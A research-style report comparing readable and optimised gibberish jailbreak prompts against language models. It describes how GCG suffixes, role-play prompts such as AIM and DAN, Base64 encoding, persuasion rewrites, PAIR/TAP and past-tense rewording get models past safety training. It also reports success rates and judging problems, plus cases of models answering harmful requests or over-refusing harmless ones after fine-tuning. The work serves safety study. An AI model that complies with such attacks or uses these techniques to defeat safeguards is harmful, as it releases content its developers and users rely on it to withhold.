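# Readable and Gibberish Adversarial Prompts, and What Each Reveals About Safety Training

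## What are gibberish and readable adversarial prompts?

An adversarial prompt is text designed to make a language model misbehave. Most research concerns prompts that get a chatbot to answer harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. Some of these prompts are readable. They set up a story, give the model a role or offer a plausible excuse, and anyone who reads them can see the trick. Others are gibberish, made of word fragments and punctuation that a computer search has strung together, and nobody can tell by reading them why they work. Researchers documented both kinds in 2023, and people who build defences still test against both. *TERM*, a defence paper from November 2026, tests against seven families of attack, including role-play, optimised nonsense, ciphers and requests in other languages.

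### Tokens, training and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

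Models acquire these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) notes that the model can also pick up biases and toxic material during this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of human preferences, so that it produces the kind of answer people rated highly. Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

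A refusal is therefore ordinary output. Nothing inside the model locks the harmful answer away. The model has merely learned to give a high probability to the words that open an apology, and the knowledge from pretraining is still there behind them. (Providers often add separate filters on what goes in and what comes out, but those are not part of the model.)

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) formally define an attack as submitting an altered version P′ of a request P that the model refuses. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original P. They distinguish jailbreaks from the errors studied in older work on fooling neural networks, such as an image classifier calling a panda a gibbon. A jailbroken model does something it is capable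 of doing but that its training was supposed to suppress.

### One example of each

A gibberish suffix is a string of tokens that is unreadable to people, found by an optimiser and appended to a request. The best-known gibberish attack comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its optimiser, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens. It then repeatedly swaps tokens in that string for others that make the model more likely to begin its reply with agreement. The result is typically a run of broken words, brackets and stray symbols.

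An adversarial prompt is readable, in the sense that matters for explanation, if its language is fluent and a person can say what it is meant to do. One example is AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", a persona prompt that circulated online and that *TERM* still includes among its tests. The user asks the model to answer as an amoral adviser with no filters, so that refusing would be out of character.

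### Perplexity

"Unreadable" is a judgment about people, and researchers wanted something they could compute. The usual stand-in is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. This means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were instead an absurd one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity would rise to about 36, even though the other three tokens are as predictable as before. A suffix made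 almost entirely of such tokens would have a far higher perplexity than that.

Perplexity depends on the model that measures it, and it doesn't always match readability. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) computed it from counts of adjacent token pairs in a nominally English-only corpus. They set a cut-off that passed 99.9 percent of natural text, then tested it on 300 harmful but plainly worded requests. The filter rejected only one of the 300 in English, but 68.7 percent of them when they were translated into Finnish. The Finnish rejections reflect the corpus, since a Finnish speaker could still read the requests.

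### What the attacker can see

White-box access means the attacker has the model itself, so they can read its probabilities and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Black-box access means the attacker can only send text and read the replies. Wei and colleagues had black-box access through a chat interface, and could not change the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) or the message history.

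GCG needs gradients, so it requires white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the one under attack. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on open models and then tried them on commercial ones such as GPT-4 and Claude, whose weights they did not have. An attack transfers when it works on a request or model it wasn't made for.

### Counting successes

The standard measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. This rate depends on two choices, either of which can change it by tens of percentage points.

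Reported success rates also depend on how many tries count. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues had reported 31 percent for GCG and 89 percent for their own method, which varies how the model samples its answers. GCG got one answer per request, while Huang's method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time, so the two percentages measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, using 160 unaltered requests from another study. They sampled each request 50 times with a high degree of randomness and got at least one "success" on 83 percent. Part of that must be because some requests were about as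 harmful as asking for tips on dating apps. Still, such a high rate without an attack makes it harder to credit an elaborate attack for its best result out of many tries.

The other choice is how to judge whether an attack succeeded. The simplest method is to check the answer against a list of refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. This is fast and repeatable, and it is still used. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main metric on about 215,000 responses, with a model judge as a check. But an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate 1,361 responses obtained with 17 jailbreak methods, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overestimated the human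 ratings by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the 17 methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so a researcher who relied on it would have tended to prefer the weaker attacks.

Model judges, which are usually a second language model that reads the request and the response and gives a verdict, do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same human labels. The best was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each. On a set of 400 responses, it agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time, while the widely used HarmBench classifier agreed 88.3 percent of the time. Boreiko and colleagues found 92 percent agreement for the HarmBench classifier on 2,000 labels of their own.

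*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much weaker performance than those figures. Using 6,642 human labels, it finds that judges do little better than chance. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 across attacks at telling harmful from harmless answers by Llama 3.1 8B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. However, people labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The two sets of results are compatible because judges are good across all responses but poor on the doubtful ones. An attack that generates thousands of answers and keeps whatever gets flagged selects those doubtful responses. Best-of-N, which resubmits a request many times with random changes to its characters, looked like the strongest attack in one of the paper's comparisons but was the weakest once the researchers corrected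 for false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that this bias may favour gibberish prompts, because nonsense suffixes may produce more confused, made-up answers that judges wrongly count as successes. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the coin-flip audit, JailJudge did best on answers produced by plain GCG (0.64) and worst on those from a GCG variant that uses a judge's verdicts to steer its search. This result covers only one judge and one model, but it suggests that optimising against a judge may reduce judging accuracy more than gibberish does.

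### Readable or not, searched for or written

Early papers tended to divide adversarial prompts into those written by people and those generated by machines. Zou and colleagues contrasted their automatic method with jailbreaks that took "significant human ingenuity". *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the same division, describing human-written attacks as readable and few enough to block one by one, and optimiser-generated attacks as unlimited gibberish that a perplexity filter can catch. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) still contrasts handcrafted prompts with optimised suffixes that are "unintelligible and opaque".

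But this conflates whether a person can read a prompt with whether a person or an optimiser wrote it. Zhu and colleagues described the split between readable handwritten prompts and gibberish optimised ones, then introduced an optimiser that writes readable prompts. Their method, AutoDAN, uses gradients, as GCG does, but it builds the suffix from left to right and favours tokens that are both likely as ordinary text and useful for the attack. The resulting prompts use strategies familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, even though the optimiser started from nothing. Liu and colleagues gave the same name to a different method that year, which evolves human-written prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping and recombining the variants that do best. This report calls the two methods AutoDAN (Zhu) and AutoDAN (Liu).

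| | An automated search found it | A person devised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent text** | AutoDAN (Zhu), AutoDAN (Liu), TAP | AIM and other role-play prompts |
| **Not fluent** | GCG | Requests in Base64, Morse code or a cipher |

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses language models to write, grade and refine the attack. Strictly speaking, AutoDAN (Liu) belongs between the columns, because it starts from prompts written by people.

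Automated attacks often produce readable prompts. Of the 18 search-based text attacks that Peláez-González and colleagues tabulate, 11 produce meaningful text. Whether an attack uses gradients does not determine whether its prompts are readable. AutoDAN (Zhu) uses gradients and produces readable prompts, while Open Sesame, a genetic algorithm, produces gibberish without them. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by origin alone, so it has to group GCG with AutoDAN (Liu) and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's. A more careful scheme, in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), classifies attacks by mechanism and has a separate label for conversations that rely mainly on a ready-made trigger and show no identifiable strategy.

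If an experiment finds that a GCG prompt and a role-play prompt transfer differently, the cause could be their readability or how they were made. Comparing GCG with AutoDAN (Zhu) comes closer to isolating readability, because both use gradients to push the model to begin its reply by agreeing.

Some attacks are neither clearly gibberish nor clearly readable. A request in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits) looks like noise, but anyone can decode it and explain the strategy, which no one can do for a GCG suffix by reading it. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, is odd but legible. A request in Scots Gaelic is fluent to those who speak it. The Scots Gaelic attack is also a reason for caution about judges. An earlier paper reported 43 percent success against GPT-4 from translation into Scots Gaelic alone, but when Souly and colleagues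 tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Best-of-N scrambling keeps the human wording and adds misspellings at random. These cases separate properties that usually occur together, since an input can be far from ordinary English and still carry a meaning that the model recovers.

### Three hypotheses

Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for why safety training fails. Input-space brittleness is the idea that models behave unpredictably on inputs far from their training text, so a search among such inputs can find some that happen to produce compliance. Peláez-González and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call adversarial robustness: training can fit rules to noise in the data, so changes that would not sway a person alter the output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines shallow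 safety alignment as safety training that changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, enough to start a refusal. Anything that gets the answer past those tokens would then meet little resistance, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as true of current models. Wei and colleagues proposed two further explanations, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Mismatched generalization means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so the model can follow some requests that it never learned to refuse. Competing objectives are a conflict between the training to follow instructions and the training to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats both explanations as still plausible.

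## Why do optimised suffixes come out as nonsense?

Optimisers produced nonsense years before anyone used them against safety training. The technique behind GCG began as a way to fool text classifiers, and it produced nonsense almost as soon as researchers let it choose whole words.

### From typos to triggers

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four categories. They wanted to find the single character change that would do the most damage without running the model once for every possible change, so they used the gradient to estimate the effects of all the changes from one forward and one backward pass. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from "World", at 57 percent confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95 percent. Changing characters at random was less effective.

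Readers can see past a typo, but swapping a whole word easily changes what a sentence means. For a second model, which classified film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the new word was close in meaning and the same part of speech. They found 41 successful examples, or 2 percent of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped that requirement. They searched for short phrases that would mislead a model when placed in front of any input. For a film-review classifier, they barred obvious sentiment words, and the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The phrases they found for GPT-2, an early language model, were also nonsense, and the researchers left grammatical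 ones to future work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to the method updating each token separately.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts that would show what a model had learned in pretraining. Their best prompt for getting a model called RoBERTa to judge film reviews added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review and let the model fill in the next word. This gave 91.4 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for a sensible handwritten prompt ("this movie was"). RoBERTa had no safety training to get around and the task was harmless, so the nonsense must have come from the search.

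### The attacks that failed

By 2023 the targets were chatbots trained to refuse, and existing optimisers mostly failed against them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two, ARCA and GBDA, on the open chatbot Vicuna. Even when the optimisers could choose 30 tokens to add after the user's question, ARCA obtained toxic output in 8 percent of cases and GBDA in 1 percent.

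The attacks on Vicuna could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because the optimisers were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the optimisers on problems known to have solutions. They fed GPT-2 huge numbers of token strings until one made it produce a very unlikely next word, then ran the optimisers to see whether they could find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of these problems and GBDA 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6 and 9.5 percent. Their failure on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept pictures, where an optimiser can adjust pixels smoothly, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text optimiser would break text-only models as well.

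Zou and colleagues published one a month later. (Carlini and Nasr worked on both papers.)

### What GCG optimises

An optimiser needs a number to push down. The probability of one particular harmful answer is a poor choice, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix tuned to one of them would be no use for other requests. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply. If x is everything the model reads before it replies, including the suffix, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the desired opening, then

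loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model is likely to start its reply with a chosen opening, in which it agrees to help and then restates the request. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix could get "Sure" alone with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

This objective assumes that a model's first few words decide whether it refuses, so a model that starts by agreeing will go on to answer. Carlini and colleagues had seen something similar in their tests, where a model that began with harmful text continued without further pushing. The assumption holds often enough to be useful, but not always. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* describes GCG suffixes that get a model to say "Sure" and then refuse. It also describes some suffixes that do more than the objective requires, since they raise the success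 rate even when the researchers have already written the agreeing opening into the model's reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed opening with an objective that adapts to the model and depends on the meaning of its answers.

### Why gradients only suggest candidates

Suppose the suffix is a single token, chosen from a vocabulary of six, and the aim is to make a model begin its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with "Ahoy". The current suffix, "the", gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.1 percent, which is a loss of 6.9.

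To the model, the suffix is a list of six numbers, with a 1 for "the" and a 0 for each of the others. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each number. Extending that slope to a complete swap gives a predicted change in loss for every possible replacement, all from one calculation. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Replacement | Predicted change in loss | Loss when tested |
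|---|---|---|
| }; | −2.4 | 7.6 |
| harbour | −1.5 | 5.3 |
| sailor | −1.1 | 3.9 |
| please | −0.2 | not tested |
| tea | +0.6 | not tested |

In this example, swapping in the token the gradient ranks highest increases the loss. The gradient is reliable only close to the point where it was measured, and swapping a token moves far from that point. An optimiser can change an image slightly and measure the gradient again, but it can't do the same with text, because no token is 98 percent "the" and 2 percent "sailor". GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on candidates from the shortlist, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Here that is "sailor", which raises the probability of "Ahoy" to 2 percent. GCG then repeats the process from the new suffix.

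A suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, allows 640,000 single swaps in each round. That is too many to test, so the search uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, which helps even when the shortlist is poor. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports an agreement of only 0.044 between the gradient's ranking of candidates and their ranking by actual loss, where 1 is perfect agreement. Penalising candidates far from the current token, where the gradient is least reliable, raised this to 0.285. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a similar search to find tokens that models handle badly, makes the same criticism and notes that AutoPrompt and GCG compensate by testing many candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. An approximation is enough because the search still makes its final choice by actual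 loss.

AutoPrompt already worked by shortlisting replacements and testing them, but it picks one position in the prompt and compares replacements only there. GCG's main change to the search is to compare swaps across all positions in the same round.

### Searching without gradients

Gradients are poor guides, but they don't seem to cause the nonsense, since attacks that don't use them produce it too. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the strongest high-perplexity attack was PRS ("prompt with random search"), which changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. PRS also includes a handwritten prompt, so its success doesn't show how well random search works alone. But its prompts have high perplexity even though it doesn't use gradients, as do those of the genetic algorithm Open Sesame.

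Gradient-free search can also favour ordinary language. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a method called BEAST that builds a prompt one token at a time, drawing candidates from the model's own predictions of what comes next. The candidates are therefore plausible continuations before they are scored. Readability seems to depend on where candidates come from and what the score rewards, while gradients mainly make the search more efficient.

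### Fluent strings are rare

GCG scores a suffix only by how likely it makes the model to open its reply with agreement. In the toy example, the winning prompt is "What is the capital of France? sailor". GCG never tested "please", which would have sounded natural. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) explains that suffixes from GCG and from its own method lack clear meaning because neither objective includes a term that constrains fluency.

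The search is free to produce nonsense, and it nearly always does because so few of the possible suffixes are readable. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of more than 20,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and found a median of 126. A 20-token string with that perplexity has a probability of 1/126²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴². Since the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, at most 10⁴² strings can be at least that probable. Strings as predictable as an ordinary prompt therefore make up at most one in 10⁴⁸ of the total. Even if we count strings with a perplexity of up to 1,000, the share is at most one in 10³⁰.

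Fluent strings would have to be implausibly better at jailbreaking than nonsense strings to make up most of the strings that work. Even if every fluent string worked and only one in 10⁴⁰ of the others did, working nonsense would still outnumber working fluent text by a hundred million to one.

The suffixes GCG finds do look like draws from that vast remainder. Zhu and colleagues measured average perplexities of 287,884 for suffixes made on Vicuna 7B, 615,979 on Guanaco 7B and 8,603 on Pythia 12B. A model that gave 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, so the first two figures mean that the measuring model assigned the tokens lower probability than blind guessing would. We would expect this of arbitrary tokens, because a language model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations and almost none on the rest. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which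 attacks models used as judges, even the most predictable GCG string for each question had a perplexity between a million and a hundred million.

GCG changes one token at a time rather than drawing strings at random, so it could in principle reach fluent text. Zhu and colleagues explain why it rarely does. Changing an early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, and at many points grammar allows only one or two tokens. After "thank you very", almost anything except "much" spoils the phrase. Most single-token changes therefore break a fluent string, while making a broken string fluent usually takes several coordinated changes, each of which may fail to lower the loss on its own.

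Some optimised suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues noticed that one contained a legible request to repeat the first sentence and include "Sure", which is close to what the objective rewards. Most suffixes had less structure, but they saw such fragments more often when they optimised one suffix for several requests and models at once. This doesn't establish whether the fragments are what make the suffixes work.

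### Asking for fluency

The obvious remedy is to add fluency to the objective. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gave GCG a second term that penalised high perplexity. As the term's weight increased, the attack's success rate soon fell below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. Zhu and colleagues tried the same idea and found a smaller drop in success. On Vicuna 7B, the penalty cut average perplexity from 287,884 to 1,143 and success on new requests from 96.4 to 86.9 percent, but the suffixes were still about nine times as unpredictable as a typical user's prompt.

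These failures don't show that fluent suffixes are impossible, just as ARCA's failure didn't show that Vicuna was safe. AutoDAN (Zhu) found fluent suffixes on the same model. In *Claudini* (2026), an optimiser has to make a model output a random string of tokens. Asking the model to repeat the string would work, but almost none of the searches found that solution.

*FLRT* (2024) reports a different problem, in which an optimiser rewarded for low perplexity found strings that were predictable to the attacked model but nonsense to people. Averaging perplexity across several models made such strings harder to find, because nonsense that happens to have low perplexity under one model is less likely to have it under two or three.

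Fluency and effect also trade off outside jailbreaking. Cardoso and colleagues search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, to learn what the feature represents. They describe an earlier method, EPO, that keeps a range of prompts with different weights on fluency, from fluent prompts that activate the feature weakly to disfluent ones that activate it strongly.

### What GCG achieved

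Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In one test, the attack succeeded if the model produced an exact harmful string. In the others, it succeeded if the model complied with a harmful request, first using a separate suffix for each request and then using a single suffix optimised on 25 requests and tried on 100 new ones. The table compares GCG's success rates, in percent, with those of AutoPrompt's search.

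| | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Vicuna: GCG | Llama 2: AutoPrompt | Llama 2: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| One suffix per request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix, new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

The exact-string results are the most trustworthy because checking for a match requires no judgement, and they also show GCG's largest lead. The other rows depend on deciding what counts as compliance. Zhu and colleagues describe Zou's check as a search for refusal phrases. They labelled 600 responses of their own by hand and found that this kind of check overstated success on Vicuna 7B by 10 percent, which is too small an error to change the overall findings.

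On Vicuna, the 2020 search obtained compliance nearly as often as GCG once it targeted the agreeing opening. Much of the advance on that model may therefore have come from the choice of target. The search method still mattered, since GBDA obtained compliance on only 4 percent of requests when each had its own suffix. On Llama 2, which was harder to break, GCG had a clear lead, especially when one suffix had to work for many requests.

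These results are for small models from 2023. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tests open models of several sizes and finds that GCG succeeds less often on larger ones.

AI has since written some better optimisers. *Claudini* gave AI coding agents more than 30 earlier methods, most of them derived from GCG, and had them write and test improvements. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, the best new method succeeded on 80 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 48 percent for the best existing one. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known techniques. The new methods still minimise the loss on a fixed target, as GCG did in 2023, and that loss has no term for fluency.

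## How do readable attacks work?

A readable attack is fluent because a person wrote it, a language model wrote it, or an optimiser chose its words from a language model's predictions. Spotting the trick is easier than explaining why it works on a model that refuses the same request when someone asks plainly.

### Role-play and competing objectives

Role-play prompts are the oldest family of readable attacks. People began sharing them online soon after ChatGPT's release. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a dense set of instructions for playing a character who ignores the rules. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods, including role-play prompts, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. When given AIM, a prompt that has the model play an amoral adviser, GPT-4 gave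 on-topic answers to 75 percent of the requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97 percent, while Claude gave none.

They attribute the success of attacks like these to competing objectives. Developers train a model to do other things besides refuse. OpenAI's published objective for InstructGPT, an earlier model, also penalises drifting too far from the pretrained model and includes a term for predicting ordinary text. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something improbable.

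To test this, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Obeying that instruction is harmless, but in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 1 when they asked plainly. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", it answered 2. In another attack, they banned the usual wording of refusals, and GPT-4 answered 8. When they reversed those rules to encourage apologies, it answered none.

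These comparisons support the explanation because they change only the content of the instruction, not the form of the prompt. But the numbers are small, and the reversed rules aren't a neutral control, since they push the model towards refusing. The required opening also never worked on Claude.

Claude refused every role-play attack, even when the request inside it was harmless, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against this strategy. It was still vulnerable to other strategies, and it answered each of the 32 requests under at least one of 28 attacks.

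### Base64 and mismatched generalization

The main experiment on mismatched generalization used Base64. A large model learns to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contains few harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 harmful requests and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude answered 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 1 because it couldn't follow the encoding, and nearly all its other replies were unclear.

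The attack worked less well when the request was in Base64 but the answer was to be in plain text. GPT-4 answered only 3 of these requests and Claude answered none, which suggests that an unfamiliar input alone is not enough to switch off refusal. Wei and colleagues infer that the model's own partly written answer also affects whether it refuses, so the attack works best when the answer is unfamiliar too.

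Encoding a request can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) finds that many attacks using ciphers or less common languages produce worse answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, probably because the model handles those forms poorly. More capable models may not have this problem.

The two explanations are compatible. The strongest attack Wei and colleagues tested combined several of these ideas and succeeded on 94 percent of requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* applies the same reasoning to a newer model, on the hypothesis that combining techniques can take a model outside its safety training even if it resists each one alone. All of this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they inferred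 what it lacked from what the models got wrong.

### Prompts written by another model

People no longer have to write readable attacks themselves. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses one language model to attack another with only black-box access. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model uses the exchange and the verdict to write an improved prompt.

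PAIR used at most 90 queries per request and succeeded on 88 percent of 100 requests with Vicuna, 73 percent with Gemini Pro and 48 percent with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4 percent with Llama 2 and 3 percent or less with two Claude models. In the same comparison, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56 percent with Vicuna and 2 percent with Llama 2.

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) describes TAP, which extends this into a branching search. In each round, the attacking model writes several refinements of each surviving prompt. An evaluator discards the off-topic ones, scores the target's answers to the rest, and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

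In PAIR, Chao and colleagues gave the attacking model instructions built around logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play, with examples of each. The search finds wording that works for a strategy the model was given, so PAIR's success doesn't show that a model without such instructions would rediscover human strategies.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, compiled a much longer list of 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any one of these techniques, then sent 33,600 rewritten prompts to GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 of the original requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60 percent of the time for some kinds of request, while threats did poorly.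 The best technique also varied with the subject of the request. Logical appeal, for example, worked better on requests involving unauthorised legal practice than on those involving political campaigning.

In a second test, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each of 50 requests. At least one attempt succeeded for 92 percent of requests on Llama 2 and on GPT-4, and for 94 percent on GPT-3.5. Each request could involve up to 400 prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of how persuasive any single prompt was. Claude models resisted the attacks. In the early rounds, attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at understanding persuasion and so respond to it more. As with Base64, greater ability may have made the model easier to attack.

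Persuasive rewriting can also change what the prompt asks for. One published example, about explosives, asks only for a high-level account of the chemistry. The judge counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, which limits this problem, but part of the effect may still come from the milder request.

### The past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned harmful requests into questions about the past, as "How do I bake bread?" might become "How did people bake bread?". They added no persona, excuse or instruction about how to answer, so the prompts lacked nearly everything that usually makes up a jailbreak.

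They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times. An attack counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge except in the last column.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
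| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

The stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, was told to require specific details in the answer. Its lower success rates suggest that many of the answers were vague. Allowing twenty attempts per request also inflates the rates, but not enough to explain the effect, since a single past-tense version succeeded on 57 percent of requests with GPT-4o.

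The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It was less successful on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion think telltale words may be enough to trigger a refusal. It was also less successful on requests for something very specific, such as a poem praising a particular event. A question about history can get general knowledge out of a model more easily than it can get a finished piece of writing.

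Requests in the future tense worked less well than requests in the past tense on every model, and hardly worked at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so not just any change of tense is enough to confuse a model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

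They favour the view that past-tense requests lie outside the examples used in safety training, a very mild form of mismatched generalization. As evidence, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the fine-tuning data and measured how often the model wrongly refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

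| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests on subjects the extra training did not cover, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But some of the improvement may have been general caution, because the model also refused many more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not train a comparison model on the same number of extra present-tense refusals, which would have helped show how much of the improvement was caution.

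The experiment also doesn't show which of their two reasons is right. Teaching a model to refuse past-tense requests would work whether it had never seen such requests in safety training or had learned that history is harmless. The results for OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, fit the second reason better. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model went ahead because the question was historical.

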